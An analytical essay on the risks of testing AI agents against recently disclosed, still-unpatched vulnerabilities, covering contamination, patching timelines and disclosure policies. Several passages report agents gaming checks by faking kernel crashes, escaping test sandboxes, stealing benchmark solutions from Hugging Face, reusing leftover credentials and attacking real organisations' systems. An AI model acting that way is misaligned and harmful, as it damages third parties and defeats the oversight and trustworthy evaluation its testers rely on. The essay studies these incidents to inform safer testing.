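# Hazards of testing AI agents on recently disclosed, still-unpatched vulnerabilities

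## Why testers want the newest vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private files or run commands on someone else's computer. AI companies and university groups now regularly test how well AI agents can exploit vulnerabilities. An agent here is a language model that can use tools to run programs, look at the results and try again. Many of these tests use real vulnerabilities in real products, and testers have good reason to prefer ones that became public only recently. However, many users have yet to fix these recent vulnerabilities on their own machines, so an attack that succeeds in the test may well succeed outside it.

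### From discovery to an installed fix

A flaw found by a researcher, an automated tool or a criminal is a zero-day vulnerability as long as the software's maintainers don't know about it. A well-meaning finder will usually tell the maintainers privately and withhold the details until a fix is out or a deadline passes, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days. If a fix reaches users within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix; otherwise it publishes when the deadline passes. Sometimes everyone who knows about a flaw also agrees to an embargo, which means saying nothing publicly before a set date.

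Eventually the maintainers write a fix, or patch, and the flaw normally receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It is now a one-day vulnerability, often called an "N-day". It is publicly known and usually has a fix, but it is still present on every system that has not installed the fix.

That last condition can hold for a long time. The patch gap runs from the moment a fix becomes public to the moment it reaches a given machine, and it has two parts. Release lag is the time between a fix appearing in public source code and the vendor shipping it to users. Adoption lag is the time users then take to install it. Writers on security use "patch gap" for either part. Ressler (2023), in *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, means release lag. The source code of Google's Chrome browser is public, so a fix is visible there before any user has it. Willis (2025),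 writing for Project Zero, observes that many people mean adoption lag, and points out an earlier delay, in which a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet added it to their own. With Linux, for example, developers repair the main version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and others then have to carry the repair into older branches and from there into products such as Ubuntu and Android.

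The patch itself is a large part of the danger, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the fix, see what changed, and work back to the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that this makes N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. Ressler tells Chrome's developers not to bother disguising fixes, because attackers will work around the disguise.

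Someone who has worked back to the flaw still needs an exploit, which uses the flaw to gain something an attacker wants. A proof of concept (PoC) is input or code that only shows the flaw can be triggered, typically by crashing the program. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, a set of 45 tasks on flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task requires one building block of an exploit, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory. Given only a description of the flaw and its patch, the strongest agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, caused a kernel fault in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but produced the required building block in 14.

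### What a one-day test consists of

The tester installs a vulnerable copy of the software on an isolated machine, gives the agent some public information about the flaw, and uses an automatic check to determine whether the attack worked.

An agent's score depends heavily on how much information it gets. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects and defined four levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent sees only the unpatched code. The second level adds a short text description of the flaw, and the third adds a record of where the program crashed. The fourth adds the patch and the repaired code, which puts the agent in the position of a one-day attacker. An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws with no description and somewhat over 9% with one. The later levels raised the rate a good deal further.

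The check has to be strict because agents find ways around loose ones. In CyberGym, a PoC counts only if it crashes the old version of the program and leaves the patched version running, which rules out crashes unrelated to the flaw. KEX-bench picks a new random target for every run, so an agent cannot pass by replaying an old answer. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws and asked for a PoC for each. In four cases, the agent faked the crash by using its debugging tool to tamper with the running kernel, and the researchers scored these as failures.

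Isolation keeps the attack away from real systems. It also keeps the agent away from the answer.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a test answer was available to the model, in its training data or through search during the test, so the score overstates the model's skill. This is hard to avoid with vulnerabilities because the CVE entry, the patch, the vendor's advisory and other people's write-ups all end up on the web, and developers train language models on large parts of the web. The 100 kernel flaws that Pu and colleagues used come from a Google reward programme, which publishes a technical write-up and working exploit code for many of the flaws after a grace period. A model trained after publication may have seen the complete solution.

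Testers in other fields might keep their questions secret, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that secrecy does not help where the material behind the questions is public, and they list cybersecurity among the fields where this is endemic. Purpose-built hacking puzzles only partly avoid this problem, and Wang and colleagues object that such puzzles often lack the complexity of real software. A genuine zero-day would avoid both problems, and Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, included one in their simulated break-ins. But a tester who uses a zero-day is handling an attack for which no fix exists.

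That leaves one-days disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish this date, so a tester can compare the model's results on flaws disclosed before and after it. If the model does about equally well on both groups, its score probably doesn't depend on memory. A drop on the newer flaws suggests that it does, provided the two groups are otherwise equally hard, and most of the trouble in practice comes from meeting that condition.

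### What the comparisons have found

The most quoted figure comes from *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which reports that agents do up to 25% better on older bugs. Its benchmark, Live-kBench, contains 534 Linux kernel bugs that an automated bug-finding system reported between April 2024 and December 2025. The benchmark tests repair rather than attack. The agent receives a crash report and has to write a patch. The benchmark then measures whether the crash goes away and whether the patch matches the kernel developer's own fix in structure and logic. A second language model judges the match by majority vote, and it agreed with human judges about 90% of the time.

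The 25% is the relative difference in how often the agent's patches matched the developer's fix. With ten attempts per bug, an agent running Gemini 3 Pro matched the fix for 33.0% of bugs fixed before the model's cutoff and 26.3% of those fixed after, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. With one attempt, it matched 15.6% and 13.0%. The gap was smaller for patches that only had to stop the crash, and it shrank with more attempts, while the gap for matching patches widened. We would expect this pattern if the model remembered fixes, since a model that has seen the developer's fix is likely to reproduce it rather than write a different one that works as well. A smaller run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed differences in the same direction.

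I would still not lean on the figure too hard.

The percentages correspond to 72 of 218 older bugs and 83 of 316 newer ones. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in eleven (p ≈ 0.09 on a standard test). The groups also differ somewhat, since about 15% of the newer bugs are in parts of the kernel where none of the older ones are.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, made a similar comparison with LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 repair tasks in 14 programming languages that they built from recent CVEs and continue to update. They tested ten models and split the tasks by each model's release date. Every model did worse on flaws published after its release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the agent frameworks. Models are usually released some months after their knowledge cutoff, so the "before" group can include flaws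 that the model never saw in training. The split is therefore only a rough way to detect memorised answers.

Luo and colleagues doubt that the models had memorised the patches. They conclude from the transcripts (the full records of an agent's reasoning, commands and results) that the models knew the older code better and so found the faulty spot sooner. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for the earlier flaws and 10.3 for the later ones. It is debatable whether this should count as contamination, because an attacker who uses the same model against the same well-known program has the same advantage, so a score that includes it is not simply wrong.

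Tests that more closely resemble attacks show a smaller drop. Pu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each asked agents to trigger known flaws and compared the results before and after the cutoff.

| Study | Task | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Match the developer's fix, ten attempts | Gemini 3 Pro | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| Pu and colleagues | Trigger a kernel flaw | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 58.6% | 52.4% |
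| Pu and colleagues | Trigger a kernel flaw | GPT-5.1 Codex | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trigger a flaw in open-source software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trigger a flaw in open-source software | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trigger a flaw in open-source software | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trigger a flaw in open-source software | o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

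None of the differences in the two attack studies is statistically significant, but this is less reassuring than it looks. The kernel study compared 58 older flaws with 42 newer ones, so it could only have detected a gap of around 20 percentage points or more. The CyberGym comparison has more flaws, but its models failed at roughly nine tasks in ten, so their success rates had little room to fall.

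*CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether recognising a flaw helps, without relying on dates. In its tasks, agents write programs that scan source code for a given kind of flaw. For 100 of these tasks, the researchers changed the names in the material but kept its meaning, so that a model would be less likely to recognise the case. The share of tasks for which Claude Opus 4.8 could give the exact CVE number fell from 10% to 1%, but its success rate fell by only three percentage points. Recognising a flaw seems to help a little, at least with this defensive task.

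There is hardly any evidence either way for exploits themselves, because testers have too few new flaws. KEX-bench covers 40 CVEs, but only three are newer than the documented cutoff of any model tested. For most models with a documented cutoff, only one is newer. Jang and colleagues therefore don't give a before-and-after rate, because it would repeatedly count the same three flaws, mostly on Windows, where tasks had lower success rates anyway. *CheckerBench* is larger but has the same problem, since only three of its 300 tasks date from after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fixed collection of flaws becomes outdated with each new generation of models, so testers who want a clean comparison have to collect new ones.

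### A late date does not help an agent that can search

Using vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training cutoff doesn't stop an agent with web access from looking up the answer during the test. The GPT-4 agent that Richard Fang and colleagues tested in 2024, for example, had web search among its tools. Angulo and colleagues treat such lookups as a separate kind of contamination, which affects the individual run rather than the benchmark, and they regard cutting off the network as the main control. The answer can also be on the test machine itself, for instance in a copy of the project's history that includes the later fix.

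Such look-ups happen, though perhaps not often. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile apps, includes an audit of 124 successful runs. In four of them the agent had consulted a published advisory, each time for the same app, whose flaw had been public since 2023. The audit uses the date of public disclosure, as well as the training cutoff, to determine what an agent could have drawn on. By that standard, even the newest one-day is not a completely clean test for an agent with internet access.

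A tester who wants a trustworthy score therefore cuts off the agent's network access and runs the test quickly, while the flaw is still newer than the model's training data. Waiting is safer, because each week more users install the fix, which leaves fewer people whom the exploits and transcripts from the test could harm. But waiting also gives write-ups of the flaw time to spread across the web, where they can enter the next model's training data.

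## How a test can do harm and how long the danger lasts

The working attacks that a one-day test produces can be used on real systems if the tester publishes too much or too early, or if someone steals them from the tester's files. An agent can also escape the test environment and attack a real system itself, which happened several times in 2026.

### What publication can give away

A published exploit saves an attacker a lot of work. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker must also find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but they think the shortage of experts has held up exploit writing the most. An exploit from a test may still need changes, because the tester's agent wrote it for one exact version of the software on one machine. This obstacle is shrinking. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in one of its security tests noticed that the Linux kernel on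 their machine had a recent, publicly known flaw. They fetched the public exploit, adapted it to the machine and took full control of the machine.

The transcript of a successful run contains the exploit, often along with earlier drafts, so deleting only the final version achieves little. A transcript also records how the agent worked out what the patch changed, which attempts failed and how it got past the software's defences. An attacker could apply that reasoning to a slightly different version of the product, on which the finished exploit would fail.

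Outside researchers, however, need transcripts to check what a tester reports. After Anthropic's agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, the company published one transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It withheld the rest to protect the affected organisations, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

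A tester who withholds exploits and transcripts may still publish the prompt, or the program that connects the model to its tools. Anyone with a capable enough model can rerun them on the same flaw and may well get a working exploit, even though neither contains an attack on any particular product. They also stay useful to attackers after everyone has patched that flaw, because they can be used on flaws disclosed later.

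The number of people who could do this depends on which model the program needs. Companies that sell access to the strongest models try to block requests for attacks, but nobody can enforce such a block on an open-weight model, which users download and run themselves. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. An agent program that needs the best commercial model today may therefore work with an open-weight one in about half a year. Attackers would want such a program, since they are moving towards autonomous attacks, according to Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

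### Theft of stored results

Someone may break into the server where a tester keeps unpublished results. AI agents did this in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities. The agents got out of their isolated environment and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the solutions. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that they broke in and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The company's later technical report adds that the agents downloaded two private files of material from CyberGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and put an encrypted copy of one on a public page.

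CyberGym uses flaws that already have fixes, so this theft probably did more damage to the benchmark than to computer users. Working exploits for flaws disclosed last month would be worth much more to a criminal.

Material left over from a test can be dangerous even if no outsider finds it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared file store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

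### Agents that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In one incident, the agent attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In another, it published a malicious software package. The package registry removed it within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

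As far as Anthropic's account shows, the agents did not need newly disclosed vulnerabilities in these incidents. In the first three, they used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and Anthropic says they exploited no complex vulnerabilities. In the fourth, the agent found a password in a file. The techniques were well known, but the weaknesses lay mostly in how each organisation had built or configured its own systems, so a vendor's patch would not have removed them.

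OpenAI's agents used a wider range of methods. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in the software that supplied their program packages, then used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. The Linux flaw on OpenAI's own machine was a one-day. It played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but it shows that a tester's own machines can be unpatched too.

Both companies had meant to keep their agents off the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave internet access to an agent running on Claude Mythos 5, and that agent also took unauthorised actions on live systems.

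Telling an agent to stay within the test is a weak safeguard. Anthropic replayed part of the incident with the malicious package and inserted a reminder of which systems the agent was allowed to touch. The agent stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Testers also can't count on noticing an incident quickly. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

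An agent that escaped from a one-day test could do damage more easily than these agents did, because it might already have a working exploit for a widely used product that few organisations have patched yet.

### How long systems stay open

The credit-rating company Moody's published an estimate of patching times in October 2026. Poireault reports that the median time from public disclosure to patching was 87 days for vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited somewhere and 107 days for those with no known exploitation. The estimate is based on data that Bitsight, a security-ratings company, supplied in February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. The 107-day figure may be the better guide for testers, since most new flaws have no record of attacks when a test begins.

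Organisations seem to respond faster when the threat is more obvious. For flaws that criminals had used in ransomware attacks, the median response time among organisations that Moody's rates was roughly 59 days, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*.

The telecommunications company Verizon gives a lower figure in its 2026 report on data breaches, summarised by Hive Security (2026). The figure covers flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists in its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. The median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. But organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. If both numbers describe the same set of flaws, the median can only cover those that organisations finished patching, because fewer than half reached that point. It would then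 exclude the systems that stayed open longest.

Some computers are patched much sooner. Xiao and colleagues describe the usual timetable for Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that automatically installs updates on an organisation's computers. The timetable starts on the day Microsoft releases a patch. By day 7 the service has offered the patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and on day 11 it forces a restart. These are planned dates, not measured ones, and they apply only to enrolled computers. A computer that has been offered the patch may still need to restart before the fix takes effect.

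Browsers get patched even faster once an update exists. Firefox downloads it in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser. The release lag can be longer, with a median of 19 days for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. During that time almost every user is exposed, even those who update promptly. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since moved its smaller releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

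Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances are at the other extreme. Their owners may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period or for new firmware from the manufacturer, and some have promised customers uninterrupted service. SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* reports that healthcare, education and public finance often patch more slowly than technology and telecommunications companies, and attributes this to complex older systems. It also reports that companies in emerging markets are more exposed, often because they lack security staff.

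### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers can be much quicker than this. In February 2026, the security software company BeyondTrust had a serious flaw in one of its products. Google's threat analysts saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*.

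The averages are harder to interpret because four figures for 2025 differ by more than seven weeks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives one from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The security company Rapid7 gives two others, and SecureWorld quotes one from Moody's.

| Source | What it measures | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time from a patch's release to exploitation | About −7 days |
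| Rapid7 | Median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue | 5.0 days |
| Rapid7 | Mean time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue | 28.5 days |
| SecureWorld | Average time from public disclosure to first exploitation | 44 days |

The mean is negative because attackers exploit some flaws as zero-days, weeks or months before a patch exists. It does not show that they turn patches into exploits instantly. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the same measure at 63 days in 2018, so it has clearly fallen, but the latest figure is little help to a tester judging any particular one-day. A flaw can also attract new attackers after disclosure. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software as a zero-day in 2025, and three more began exploiting it after the patches came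 out.

Rapid7's figures tend to overstate the delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation, because CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after someone has exploited it. The figures are still falling, and in 2024 the median was 8.5 days and the mean 61.0. The mean is much higher because some flaws enter the catalogue long after publication, so a first month without reported exploitation does not prove that a flaw is safe.

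These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority. Rapid7 counted 146 serious, newly disclosed vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about 0.8% of those disclosed. Google's analysts, who count differently, found 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Over those eight months, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. A flaw that a tester picks at random will therefore probably never be attacked, unless something makes it unusually easy or attractive to exploit, as a published exploit might.

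The same analysts attribute the rise in 2026 to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, rather than to a large increase in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches, announcements and PoC code than to search for unknown flaws. If so, material from a test could help attackers even when it is far from a finished exploit.

### A worked patching curve

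A simple model shows what a median of 87 days implies. Suppose that half of all vulnerable systems have the patch after 87 days, and that the remaining systems always install it at the same rate, about 0.8% of them per day. The share still open on day *t* is then

2^(−*t*/87).

On day 7, when six groups were already attacking BeyondTrust's product, about 95% of systems in this model would still be open.

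Real patching is less even, because some organisations install nearly every patch within weeks, while others take a year or never do it. The quick organisations patch first, so slow ones own a growing share of the systems still unpatched, and the overall rate of patching falls. The second column of percentages below is based on two equal groups of systems. Half of the first group is patched after 30 days, and half of the second after 420 days. I chose these numbers so that the overall median is again 87 days.

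| Days after disclosure | Still open, constant rate | Still open, fast and slow groups |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 92% |
| 30 | 79% | 73% |
| 90 | 49% | 49% |
| 180 | 24% | 38% |
| 365 | 5% | 27% |

The two populations have the same median and look similar for the first three months. After a year, the mixed one has about five times as many unpatched systems. Its tail would be longer still if some systems never received the patch, for instance because the manufacturer had stopped supporting them or the owner had forgotten about them. A tester who knows only the median can estimate the danger in the first weeks fairly well, but not how much remains after six months or a year.

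The curve also depends on the product. Under the constant-rate model, 92% of systems are still unpatched on day 11. That figure is far too high for office computers enrolled in Windows Autopatch and too low for a hospital device that gets new firmware once a year. For open-source software, the count of days should start when the fix appears in the source code, so that it includes the delay before the fix is released.

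### What a release adds

The number of open systems is only one part of the harm that a publication can be expected to cause. A rough estimate is

expected extra harm = systems still open × added chance of a successful attack on each × loss per attack.

Suppose that 10,000 systems had the flaw at first, that publishing an exploit raises each still-vulnerable system's chance of being successfully attacked by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful attack costs the victim $50,000. With the constant-rate curve, publishing on day 7 would cause an expected $475,000 of extra harm, and publishing on day 180 about $120,000. With the mixed population, the day-180 figure is $190,000. Apart from the curves, these inputs are all invented. The expected harm is proportional to each of them, so it would be ten times as high if publishing raised the chance of attack by ten times as much.

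Releasing an exploit from a benchmark does harm only to the extent that it raises the chance of an attack. It may change very little if attackers are already using a good public exploit, but if nobody else has managed to write one, it could make attacks possible that would not otherwise have happened, at least for a while. A tester therefore has to find out what attackers already have, as well as how many people have patched.

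Waiting may also help less than the fall in the number of open systems suggests. The added chance of attack covers the whole time a system stays open after publication. In the mixed population, nearly all the systems still open on day 180 belong to the slow group, and half of those would still be open 420 days later, which gives attackers plenty of time. The loss per attack may also be higher if medical and industrial equipment makes up more of the remaining systems.

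Waiting for one flaw to be patched does little to reduce the danger from an agent program, because an attacker can run the program on whichever flaw is newest. If results are stolen, the thief chooses the date. An agent that escapes does so during the test, and if the tester chose the newest possible flaw, almost every affected system will still be vulnerable then.

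## What disclosure rules say, and what they leave to testers

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to wait before publishing a flaw, usually one that only the finder knows about. Many organisations that look for such flaws now follow written policies. Almost none of these policies cover a tester who builds an exploit for an already public flaw, although some of the reasons behind them still apply.

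### From a private report to full details

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report. When Claude found a flaw in Firefox, for example, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine and two more confirmed it. The company then reported it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a proposed patch.

The finder usually sets a deadline. If the maintainer doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor. They plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact.

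When the fix is ready, the maintainer releases it with an advisory, a short notice listing the affected versions and the fixed one. The finder's full report, which explains how the flaw works and often includes a PoC, may come out the same day or weeks later. The time between the advisory and the full report is most relevant to a tester, because the flaw is already a one-day and only the details of how to exploit it are still secret.

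### How long finders wait

Until 13 November 2026, Project Zero waited an extra 30 days after a fix before publishing a flaw's details. Willis (2021) introduced this delay to give users time to install the fix. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team will now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. This 90-day period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

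The change doesn't always leave users with less time. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* used fixes on day 47 and day 83 as examples. The table adds a faster vendor and shows how long users would have between the fix and publication of the details under each rule.

| Day of the fix | Old rule | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | 80 days | 50 days | 20 days |
| 47 | 30 days | 43 days | 13 days | Details come 17 days before the fix |
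| 83 | 30 days | 7 days | Details come 23 days before the fix | Details come 53 days before the fix |

Under the new rule, the faster a vendor repairs a flaw, the more time its users have. As the period shrinks, more flaws may become public before a fix exists. A tester who picks the newest public flaw would then sometimes work on one that has no patch yet.

Silvanovich gives two main reasons for the change. Language models have made it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw independently. They have also made working back from a patch to the flaw so quick that she considers zero days a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time attackers need. Keeping details private after a fix can therefore give users a false sense of safety. The change also has a practical reason, which is that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year,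 and it can't negotiate with the vendor over each one.

Vendors told Project Zero that shortening its deadlines immediately would expose users while the vendors were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that developers might put Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The team responded by phasing in the shorter deadlines.

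Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws its models find (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It also cites a rising rate of rediscovery, but it kept a waiting period after the fix. The company can announce a flaw once a patch is out but generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details (*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). It may wait longer if the patch is hard to install or the flaw affects unusually many systems, and less if the details are already public.

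OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed publication date. The company normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it makes exceptions if, for instance, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer has not acted with proper diligence. The security company VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats any published patch as public disclosure.

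| Policy | Deadline | Wait after a fix | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, as Silvanovich describes it | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | None | 7 days |
| CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* | 45 days | None specified | May publish earlier |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days | 7 days |
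| OpenAI | None | None specified | May publish without consent |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | None | 7 days |

These organisations wrote their own rules and can depart from them. OpenAI reserves the right to do so, and Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had not published some serious flaws even though their 90 days had passed. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. The volume of reports is probably part of the reason. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight.

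### Embargoes and quiet fixes

Some flaws affect so many products that the maintainer alone can't protect users. In 2026, researchers found two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, the security company Wiz, the network company Cloudflare and others worked privately for two months to prepare protections before the flaws became public.

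OpenAI then proposed a general procedure for such cases, summarised in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026). Maintainers and researchers first build a fix and test it, partly by having advanced models look for ways around it. They then give a head start to organisations that need one, such as hosting companies, and bring in government agencies. Once the plans are firm, the maintainers tell more companies, and after the patch ships, the group publishes guidance. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which may include a working exploit. The group reconsiders its timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it or repairs stall.

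Google Project Zero declines by default to share its reports with third parties. In its experience, embargo groups increase the risk of leaks, slow patches and choose their members inconsistently. An embargo also can't stop an outsider from finding the same flaw. Wiz, for example, discovered both PHP vulnerabilities independently of the team that found one of them with OpenAI's model.

Open-source fixes are public from the start, so developers can withhold only the information around them. Mozilla restricts access to a fixed security bug's entry in its bug tracker until most users have received the update, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. The entry contains the original report and the developers' discussion, which would save an attacker work.

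Linux kernel developers also publish their fixes. They often describe the bug without mentioning that an attacker could exploit it, and discuss that risk on private mailing lists. At first, the fix looks like any of the thousands of other kernel fixes. Google Project Zero doubts that this helps much and regards a public source patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix.

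A test can undo either kind of secrecy. If an agent receives an unlabelled patch and works out how to attack the old code, its transcript contains the details the developers left out.

### What a tester owes when the flaw is already public

Each of these policies covers flaws that the organisation found or that someone reported to it. A tester who takes a flaw from the public catalogue has nothing new to report about the flaw itself, but may have the first working exploit for it.

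*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents the patches for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An agent running Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was not available to the public, exploited 18 of them to run code of its choice. Disclosure deadlines do not cover what the researchers should do with those 18 exploits.

Telling the maintainer can still be useful. The maintainer knows about the flaw but may think it only causes crashes, and an exploit would be a reason to release the update sooner or warn users more strongly. Lee and Brumley note that Google pays for such exploits through its v8CTF programme, which offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits one that works against the version of V8 then in use, even if the flaw is already known.

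The ordinary disclosure rules apply if the agent finds a way around the patch, because the tester has then discovered a zero-day. This is a realistic possibility, since Google Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. A tester who runs a benchmark such as CyberGym should therefore investigate any PoC that also crashed the patched program before publishing it, because it may have exposed an incomplete fix.

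Waiting for users to patch also makes sense regardless of who found the flaw. Anthropic waits 30 days after a fix to give users time to install it, and a tester's exploit endangers the same users. But 30 days is short compared with the median patching time of 107 days that Moody's found for flaws with no known exploitation. If systems were patched at a constant rate with that median, about 82% would still be unpatched on day 30.

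Mozilla's condition, that most users must have the update, adapts better to different products. It would allow publication fairly soon for a browser that updates itself, but only after about three and a half months for the organisations in the Moody's estimate. But an outside tester often can't count how many users have updated and has to rely on estimates like Moody's.

Finally, testers have to decide which details to omit. Silvanovich and Anthropic both allow earlier publication when the details are already public, but a tester could easily misapply that exception to a one-day. The catalogue entry and the patch may be public when a reliable exploit is not, and publishing the exploit would then give attackers something new.

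### What academic conferences add

Conferences review security papers for ethics, but their disclosure rules have the same gap. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for instance, has advised authors that telling the vendor about a vulnerability they discover 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations. With a one-day, the vendor usually knew about the flaw before the test began, so a tester can meet that standard without doing anything to protect users who haven't patched.

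Open-science rules, by contrast, favor release. Since 2025, the USENIX Security Symposium has expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify whatever they withhold. It also requires them to discuss the ethics of their work. Researchers who run a one-day test can cite the danger to unpatched systems to justify withholding exploits, but they have to make that case themselves. They could also let reviewers inspect the exploits privately, which would allow some checking without a public release.

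The months between submission and a conference give users extra time to patch. Users lose that time if researchers post a preprint with their code as soon as they finish. A company that reports its tests on its own website may face no outside ethics review.

### The arguments for publishing and for waiting

Supporters of full disclosure want the details of a flaw published quickly, even if no fix exists. They objected when CERT/CC (2000) adopted its 45-day deadline. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting for the vendor helped criminals, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

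Google Project Zero supports publication by citing how vendors have responded. For over a decade, its researchers had tried letting vendors choose the publication date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the team's deadlines, vendors fixed about 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws in time, as of July 2025. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. These figures don't separate the effect of deadlines from other improvements in the industry, but they show that most vendors could meet a 90-day limit.

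This argument is weaker for one-days, since the vendor has usually already fixed the flaw. Publishing an exploit might still pressure companies that build on the vendor's code to adopt the fix.

Defenders can also use technical details to check whether a patch works, detect some attacks and decide which updates to install first. Google Project Zero argues that attackers will study the patch anyway, while most defenders lack the resources to do the same analysis. A working exploit from a test could be especially useful, because defenders can use it to check whether a defence stops a complete attack.

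Google Project Zero defends publishing its own proofs of concept partly by arguing that nearly all of them would need substantial further work before anyone could use them in an attack. It accepts that criminals may quickly reuse an exploit that covers every step. Tests that reward agents for completing an attack tend to produce exploits much closer to these complete exploits, so testers can't simply rely on Project Zero's argument.

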